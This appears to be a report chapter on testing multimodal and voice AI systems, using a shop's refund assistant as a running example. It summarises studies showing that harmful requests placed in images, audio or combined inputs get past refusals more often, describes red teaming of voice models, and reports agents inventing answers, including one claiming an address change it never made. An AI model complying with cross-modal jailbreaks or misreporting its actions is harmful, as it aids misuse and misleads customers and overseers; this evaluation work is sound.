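The audit left out benchmarks that need sound, so this evidence doesn't cover it. The same controls would work for sound if testers muted the video, played the soundtrack without the picture, or attached the wrong soundtrack. If a customer films a smoke alarm that won't stop beeping and the assistant gives the same answer with the sound off, it isn't using the sound. Speech has its own problems, which need separate tests.

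### Two tests that rank people and models differently

Song and colleagues collected 840 of the hardest questions that passed their controls. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 79.3% of the questions it was given when it could use tools to crop, enlarge and step through the frames, and 18.7% when it had only the text. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5% with the tools and 20.7% with only the text. Human volunteers scored 55.0%.

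On the video tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 51.1% and people scored 91.9%. Both papers appeared in October 2026, so the models had not changed much between them, but the questions were chosen differently. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if three reviewers in turn approved it, which left 522 of 3,466 drafts, and people were bound to do well on those. Song and colleagues kept questions that small models had failed, whether or not people found them easy, and a program that can inspect every frame has an advantage on some of them.

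Neither result shows that models are better or worse than people at understanding video in general. The first test may be more informative for a company that wants to monitor a car park for hours, and the second for one that wants a robot to notice a toddler heading for the stairs.

On the same questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 19.8 points higher with the tools than with a fixed set of frames. The model had checked the answer key against the frames, which might have favoured questions it reads correctly.

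### The same request in another form

Safety testers need to know whether a model that refuses a typed request will also refuse it in a picture or a recording. Comparing results from a text benchmark and an image benchmark can't show this, because the two contain different requests. Testers have to present the same request in each form.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, built such a test, AdvBench-Omni, from the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They converted each request into 11 forms using fixed rules, because an image generator might have changed the meaning. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of the requests when they came in a single kind of input, and about 75% when they came in a combination. MiniCPM-o-2.6's refusal rate fell to about 50% for combined inputs. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the person asking, so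 these figures don't measure how much harmful help the models gave.

The models seem to recognise the danger less strongly when inputs are combined. Wang and colleagues measured a pattern of activity inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that goes with refusing. It was 45% to 72% as strong for combined inputs as for text.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, September 2026) reports that the share of harmful replies rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points when the researchers moved a whole harmful instruction from text into an image. They also compared this new form with three existing tests that already used pictures. Across all four comparisons, the share rose by an average of 7.0 points and increased in 126 of 156 cases. The rise ranged from 3.7 points for a Qwen model to 9.3 for a LLaVA model.

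All the models in these two safety tests are open, and most are small. Leading models have had far more safety training, so the figures may not apply to them.

The best evidence on larger commercial models comes from Pan and colleagues, who tested four of Google's Gemini models. They chose Gemini because it was the only commercial family whose interface accepted sound, pictures and text together. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies to requests they had understood.

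| Model | One kind of input | Text with a picture, video or sound | Text with sound and a picture or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |

The same weakness therefore appears in commercial models, at least in the Gemini family, and it didn't shrink steadily with each release. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on single inputs but more than twice as badly on combinations, so a developer who retested only with single inputs would have missed the decline. Google has released newer models since, and none of these three studies gives harmful-reply rates for the current models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

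Lee and colleagues tested whether commercial models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. On one data set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 2.5 times as likely to follow the passage consistently when it came as an image as when it came as text. For GPT-5.4, the ratio was 1.4. GPT-4o favoured images on one data set and text on the other. When a text and an image disagreed, 8 of the 13 models on one data set switched which one they favoured depending on which came first.

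A shop's assistant might give a photographed delivery note more weight than the same note typed into the chat, or decide a claim differently depending on which one the customer sends first. Either result would matter to the shop, even though it isn't about safety. The shop can check by running the same 50 claims in both forms and both orders.

### When failing to understand looks like safety

A model that can't read an image can't follow a harmful instruction in it, so it will get a good safety score on tests that use such images. It may become more dangerous when its developer improves its ability to read images.

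Pan and colleagues deal with this by asking a separate, harmless question about each input, to find out whether the model can describe it. They then calculate the rate of harmful replies only among the inputs that it understood:

$$\text{conditional rate}=\frac{\text{understood and answered harmfully}}{\text{understood}}$$

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests as pictures. The first understands 40 and gives a harmful reply to 12 of those. The second understands 95 and gives a harmful reply to 19 of those. The first model looks safer when all requests are counted, with harmful replies to 12% against 19%, but it is worse when only the requests each model understood are counted, at 30% against 20%.

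The 12% describes what would happen if somebody sent these pictures today, while the 30% indicates the risk from the next version, which will probably read more of them. Comparing models by the conditional rate can be misleading, because each model is scored on a different set of requests. The 40 that the first model understood may have been the plainest ones, and those could be easier or harder to refuse than the rest. A fairer comparison would use only requests that both models understood.

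The correction also depends on the five language models that voted on whether each input had been understood and whether each reply was harmful. On a sample of 500 replies, their verdict on harm matched that of human annotators 89.6% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a jump from 7% to 28%, but not to rank two models that differ by one percentage point.

Models differed in which kind of input produced the lowest safety score, so developers can't test only the kind that produced the lowest score in someone else's model.

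A safety fix made with one kind of input may work less well on others. Pan and colleagues retrained MiniCPM-o-2.6 with safety examples made of pictures and text. Its conditional rate of harmful replies dropped from 62% to 14% for requests with pictures and text, but only from 61% to 25% for requests that also included sound. After any safety fix, testers should therefore repeat the tests in every form the product accepts, along with harmless requests in the same forms.

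### The photographs people really take

Curated images are mostly sharp, well lit and centred on their subject. A benchmark of clean product pictures therefore leaves out images that the shop's customers will send, such as a photo of a kettle taken at night under a yellow kitchen lamp, with a thumb over the serial number, or a screenshot of the courier's tracking page with the order number cropped out.

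*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much image quality problems affect models' ability to identify household products in photographs. It tested four models on 1,859 photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, was right for 98% of the photographs without quality problems, 75% of those with problems such as blur, rotation or a product partly out of the frame, and 69% of those with several problems.

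The error rate rises from 2% on clean images to 25% on flawed ones. If half of a service's photographs had some flaw, the model would be right about 86.5% of the time, compared with 98% on a benchmark of clean images. Part of the gap may come from the products rather than the photography, since the models also had trouble with round cans and panels of nutrition facts. The four models are now old, and newer ones may cope better with blur, though no model can read a brand name that is outside the picture.

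The users in this study also have more trouble catching mistakes than a sighted customer, who can see that the tin contains tomatoes and not peaches. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants noticed only about half of an object recogniser's errors. Testers should therefore penalise a confident wrong answer more than a request for another photograph, and report how often the system makes that request when it should.

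Uploads can also fail altogether. Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions about pictures that they had not attached, and every model they tested confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, it named diseases far more often than it said the patient was healthy. The image-withheld control is therefore useful for testing products as well as benchmarks. The shop should send its assistant a complaint with no photograph attached, and the assistant should fail the test if it describes the crack.

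Garg and colleagues tested their models on stored photographs, so the study doesn't show what people would have done after a wrong answer. A field test could show this, but field tests are more intrusive when they involve pictures. A photograph of a kettle may also show a hospital letter, or a child or neighbour who hasn't agreed to be in the test. More than half of the 86 blind and low-vision people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed said they would use only AI, not a human helper, when privacy mattered most. The pictures they send to an AI may therefore be the ones they least want a tester to see.

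Removing names from a chat log leaves most of the test intact, but blurring faces and documents in a photograph changes the input, sometimes in the part that confused the model. The shop could have its software score the original picture and then delete it, but nobody could later check whether the score was right. For pictures that staff need to see, the shop could recruit 50 customers, explain who will look at their photographs, and ask them to photograph a faulty product at home without tidying up first.

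## Speech and live conversation

If the shop also puts its refund assistant on the telephone, the audio will carry each customer's accent and mood, clues to their age and identity, and background sounds such as traffic, the television and other people in the room. Only a customer's tone shows whether "Great, thanks" means that she is pleased or that she is about to hang up.

Timing also matters in a live call. In a chat window each side finishes its message before the other replies, but on the phone people pause mid-sentence, cut in, and say "mm-hmm" while the other person is talking. A three-second delay hardly matters in a chat, but on a call it may make the caller think the line has gone dead. A voice system that can listen and speak at the same time is called full-duplex.

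Developers build voice systems in two main ways. In a cascade, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly. A cascade usually loses the caller's tone at the first step, including any sarcasm in "Great, thanks," but testers can read the transcript to find out whether an error came from the transcription or the language model. A speech-to-speech model gives them no such transcript.

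### Reading a text test aloud

The easiest way to test a voice model is to have a synthetic voice read out an existing text benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early example, in which OpenAI converted written test questions to audio, played them to the model and scored the words of its replies. On one set of safety tests, 95% of replies to text were safe, compared with 93% of replies to audio. This kind of test shows whether a model's knowledge and refusals carry over to speech, and testers can reuse thousands of items along with their answer keys.

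OpenAI also listed the method's limitations. If the synthetic voice mispronounces a word, the test may count the resulting error against the model. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud. The recordings may lack the intonation, background noise and crosstalk of real calls. A transcript of the reply won't show whether the model made a strange noise or changed its voice halfway through.

Big Bench Audio, a current test of this kind, has 1,000 reasoning questions read in 23 synthetic voices, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The best models now get almost everything right. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model and Provider Leaderboard* gave Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus 99.2% on these questions but only 54.6% on simulated customer-service calls. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 91.7% on the questions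 and 30.1% on the calls. A high score on the reasoning questions therefore doesn't mean that a model handles calls well.

Testing with a reading voice also can't show whether a system uses the speaker's tone. The shop could have an actor say "Great, thanks" once cheerfully and once sounding annoyed, and check whether the reply changes. People should judge the replies, because Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that automated judges sometimes seemed to infer emotion from the words rather than the voice.

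### Customer service by telephone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on whole calls, using 278 customer-service tasks from an existing text benchmark (114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecoms). In one task, a caller wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent has to identify the caller, follow the company's policy and change the right records. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result.

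A language model wrote each caller's lines, a synthetic voice spoke them, and the researchers passed the sound through a simulated phone line. The two sides exchanged audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so they could talk over each other. In the "clean" condition, callers had American accents, did not interrupt and had no background noise. In the "realistic" condition, they had varied accents, background noise and a patchy line. They also coughed, interrupted, said "mm-hmm" and said things like "hold on" to somebody else.

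GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed fewer. xAI's agent fell from 51% in clean audio to 38% in realistic audio, OpenAI's from 49% to 35%, and Google's from 31% to 26%.

To find out what caused the drop, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the retail tasks.

| Retail tasks completed | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
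| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With all of these | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect varied widely between companies. xAI's agent lost 18 percentage points, OpenAI's lost 11 and Google's lost 1. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 114 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 4.7 points, so the test can't establish that noise harmed xAI's agent or that interruptions helped it.

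The agents also made different mistakes. OpenAI's replied quickly and seldom interrupted, but it ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides it should have ignored. xAI's ignored 57% of them but interrupted callers nearly once per turn. Google's often failed to reply, or to stop talking when the caller cut in. Developers have to balance these faults, because an agent that ignores more coughs may also ignore a caller trying to correct it.

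Two reviewers then examined 91 failed calls to find the first serious error in each. The agent made that error in 77 calls and the simulated caller in 14. Of the agents' errors, 29 were mistakes in reasoning, 26 were mishearings, 12 were fabrications and 10 were timeouts or failures to respond. In one fabrication, an agent told a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it had changed nothing.

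Agents failed most often at identifying the caller. They got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and then couldn't open the account. But they also made enough reasoning errors that better speech recognition alone wouldn't fix the agents.

### How much of the gap comes from speech

The 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent in clean audio can't be attributed to speech alone, because GPT-5 could think for as long as it needed, while a voice agent has to answer before the caller gets impatient. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, completed 54% of the tasks, only three points more than xAI's voice agent. Their averages are close partly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4.1 completed 76% of the retail tasks and 34% of the telecoms tasks, while xAI's agent completed 48% and 58%.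 To isolate the effect of speech, researchers would need to test one model as text and as voice with the same time to think.

The simulated callers also make the results less certain. They had perfect memories and more patience than real people, and they spoke only English. The caller made the first serious error in nine (21%) of the 43 failed clean-audio calls that reviewers examined. Those calls all involved tasks that text agents could do, so the share may be different for other failed calls. If it were the same, simulator errors could account for up to ten of the 49 points that xAI's agent lost in clean audio.

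Three of the paper's four authors work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and so has a commercial interest in how such agents are measured. The tasks and code are public, so others can check the work.

The testing of accents is weaker. The accents came from synthetic voices, and each belonged to an invented caller with a particular manner of speaking, so an agent that did worse with one of these callers might have had trouble with the manner rather than the accent. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and varies the accent separately.

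### The same caller with a different accent

Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight or getting help from an IT department. Their callers are also software, but a second program checks whether each caller followed its instructions. In a trial with four systems, this program rejected 12% of the calls, and the researchers reran them before scoring anything.

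Some of the calls were repeated with a French accent, with café noise, and with both. The cascades completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks with the accent, 10 fewer with the noise and 19 fewer with both. The accent did not significantly reduce the speech-to-speech models' accuracy, but noise made their timing worse.

xAI's agent in *τ-Voice* was also a speech-to-speech model, and accents hurt it badly. The studies don't contradict each other, because EVA-Bench didn't include that agent and used only one accent. A shop in Glasgow can't tell from either of them how well a product will understand its customers.

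EVA-Bench also checks the audio of the agent's replies. An agent can generate the right refund reference but mispronounce one letter, and the customer has no way of noticing. To pass on accuracy, an agent must leave the database in the right state, stick to the facts and the policy, and say the important details correctly. To pass on experience, it must time its replies well, keep the conversation moving and be brief. No system had a pass rate above 50% on both accuracy and experience. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to look something up.

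Single calls also made the systems look more dependable than they were. One cascade built on GPT-5.4 passed the accuracy test in 50% of its calls. In five attempts at each scenario, it passed at least once in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five was 22%.

### Good manners and misheard order numbers

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer speech-to-speech systems in August 2026, over 3,825 simulated conversations. Five groups of tasks cover banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics. In the sixth, the agent has to guide a pedestrian through an imaginary city without seeing which way the person is facing.

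The best system, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of the tasks. Scores varied widely by subject. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67% of the travel tasks but 20% of the banking tasks, so a good score on travel tasks is weak evidence that a system will handle banking calls well.

The systems misheard about 17% of the details that callers gave to identify themselves. If the shop asks for an order number and a postcode, and the errors are independent, the chance of mishearing at least one is

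$$1-0.83^2\approx 31\%$$

A shop's voice assistant can recover from mishearing a customer by reading the details back, so the shop should test whether the assistant does this and whether it detects when the customer says the details are wrong.

Conversational skill was a poor guide to whether the caller got help. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic correctly ignored at least 96% of the distractions in every group of tasks, more than any other system, but completed only about 1% of the tasks. An agent that does very little will also rarely react to distractions such as a cough, so testers need to report conversational behaviour and task completion together, as Bhosale and colleagues recommend.

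### Newer scores, and calls with people

Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score on its benchmark for voice agents rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026. Most of the rise came when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it speaks, which supports the view that much of the original gap was in reasoning rather than hearing.

By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Phonic 1 at 79.9%, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6% on τ-Voice 2.0, a later version of the test. These scores are close to the 85% that GPT-5 achieved in text, but the comparison is rough because the version changed. GPT-Live-1 also had extra instructions and a differently configured caller.

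Scores can also depend on who runs the test. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which has 67% on Sierra's leaderboard. If two organisations' scores for the same model can differ by about 15 points, a lead of three or five points in a table doesn't mean much.

Artificial Analysis also has people talk to the models. Each participant carries out the same errand, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unidentified models and says which was better. Success rates are much higher in these conversations than in the simulated customer-service calls. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 39.8% of the simulated calls but succeeded in 89.8% of the conversations in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, with a 95% interval of about 86% to 93%.

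The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded in 93.2% of the conversations with people and 30.1% of the simulated calls, while a version that spends longer thinking scored 89.1% and 68.6%. The errands in the conversations with people are probably easier than the customer-service tasks in the simulated calls, and people may rephrase a request more helpfully than the simulator does. A shop can learn more from the errands if its callers mostly want to know whether a refund has gone through. The simulated calls are more relevant if callers want to exchange one item, return another and change their address.

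Longer reasoning also delays a model's reply. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 96.6% on the questions read aloud when allowed to reason at length, but took three seconds to start speaking. With minimal reasoning, it took one second and scored 71.3%. Participants liked the faster version at least as much, so a shop that tested only preference could buy the version that makes more mistakes. The trade-off may be easing, since Phonic 1 scored 98.9% with a delay of 0.6 seconds.

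### Red teaming a voice

A voice system needs red teaming for the same harms as a text system, plus some that exist only in sound. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them. They began with single exchanges on early versions and finished with live conversations in the phone app.

One such harm is voice imitation, which could help a fraudster impersonate someone. In rare cases, GPT-4o also imitated the user's voice by accident. OpenAI restricted the model to a few approved voices and added a filter that stops the conversation if it detects another one. The filter caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's own tests, though it could also cut off harmless conversations in languages other than English. Red teams have to listen to the audio to find this fault, because it doesn't show up in a transcript.

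OpenAI has since added an inaudible mark to audio from its newer voice models, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The mark can help someone check a suspicious recording afterwards, but it won't warn a person during a fake call, and other companies' models may not add one. The shop shouldn't accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. Its red team should check whether the assistant skips the security questions when a caller sounds upset or in a hurry.

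Another danger is that a model will guess things about people from how they sound. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence or religion, which nobody can determine from a voice, and to answer cautiously when asked about an accent. An early version responded correctly 60% of the time and the released one 84%. OpenAI also trained the model not to name a private person from their voice. The released version correctly refused in 98% of tests, up from 83% for the early version. Here too, testers need to include legitimate requests that a model should still answer, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, which GPT-4o did in 83% of cases.

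Refusals can also fail in speech. The scores of 95% and 93% suggest that GPT-4o's refusals mostly carried over to speech, but those tests used clean recordings. Testers saw signs that its safeguards were weaker with poor sound, background noise, echoes or interruptions. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no rate, but it is still a good reason to repeat safety tests with poor audio and with the combinations of sound, pictures and text that a product accepts.

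Testing with synthetic voices may also give the wrong idea of progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of difficult safety tests, one with synthetic speech and one with recordings from users who had agreed to share them. One category covers emotional reliance, in which people come to depend on the model for support. On synthetic speech, the new model scored 0.91 for safe replies in this category, compared with 0.72 for the old one. On real recordings, the new model scored 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the old one. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but the large improvement on synthetic speech did not appear on real recordings.

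OpenAI points out that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous than written prompts, and that some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. Developers need recordings of these conversations, but they also need written prompts, which can cover dangers that rarely appear in recordings. OpenAI chose hard cases for both sets, so neither measures how often the model gives unsafe replies in ordinary use.

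The red team for GPT-Live also covered scams, self-harm, distorted audio and callers who sound like children. It attacked the models without the product's other safeguards, which can interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning or end the call. The shop has to test those safeguards as well, with both honest and hostile callers.

### Which speakers, and where

A field test of a voice system can produce a good average while failing a whole group of callers. Suppose that 95% of the shop's callers have accents the assistant handles well and that it settles 92% of their claims. It settles only 50% of claims from the other 5%. The overall rate is

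$$0.95\times 92\%+0.05\times 50\%=89.9\%$$

The system fails half the callers in the smaller group, more than six times the failure rate for everyone else. The shop would probably still be happy with the overall success rate of 90%.

An update can make this worse while the average improves. If the rate rises to 93% for the larger group and falls to 35% for the smaller one, the overall rate goes up to 90.1%.

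A random sample of 200 calls would include only about ten from the smaller group, too few to reveal the problem. If five of those ten failed, the 95% interval for the group's failure rate would run from about 24% to 76%. To estimate the rate to within ten points, the shop needs about 100 callers from the group, and it would have to sample around 2,000 calls to get them by chance. It is cheaper to recruit 100 people from each group. The shop can then report each group's results separately and weight them by the groups' real shares of calls when calculating the average.

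The groups should include the main regional and foreign accents among the shop's customers, people speaking a second language, older people, and people who stammer or have another speech impairment. Some of them should phone from a street, a car or a kitchen with the radio on, and some with a weak signal or on speakerphone. The shop should test accents and noise together, because the cascades in EVA-Bench lost nearly twice as much with both as with either alone.

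The shop can test six groups of speakers in four kinds of place with 600 calls if it spreads each group's 100 callers evenly across the places. That gives it 100 calls for each group and 150 for each place. Testing 100 callers in every combination of group and place would take 2,400 calls. The 25 calls in each combination are too few to measure a precise rate, but enough to reveal a very high failure rate.

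Recordings of real calls are a useful step between synthetic voices and a field test. Barres, who co-wrote *τ-Voice*, also lists μ-Bench, which has 4,270 human-checked utterances from real customer calls in five regional varieties of language. It tests only whether software transcribes words correctly. A recorded caller can't repeat an order number more slowly or lose patience, so the shop still needs live calls.

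The shop should count how often callers have to repeat themselves, ask for a person or hang up. It has to treat an abandoned call as a failure unless it learns otherwise. If it scores only completed calls, the results will leave out the people the assistant understands worst. The shop also needs callers' permission to keep the recordings. As with photographs, hiding a customer's identity can spoil the test, because replacing her voice with a synthetic one would remove her accent.
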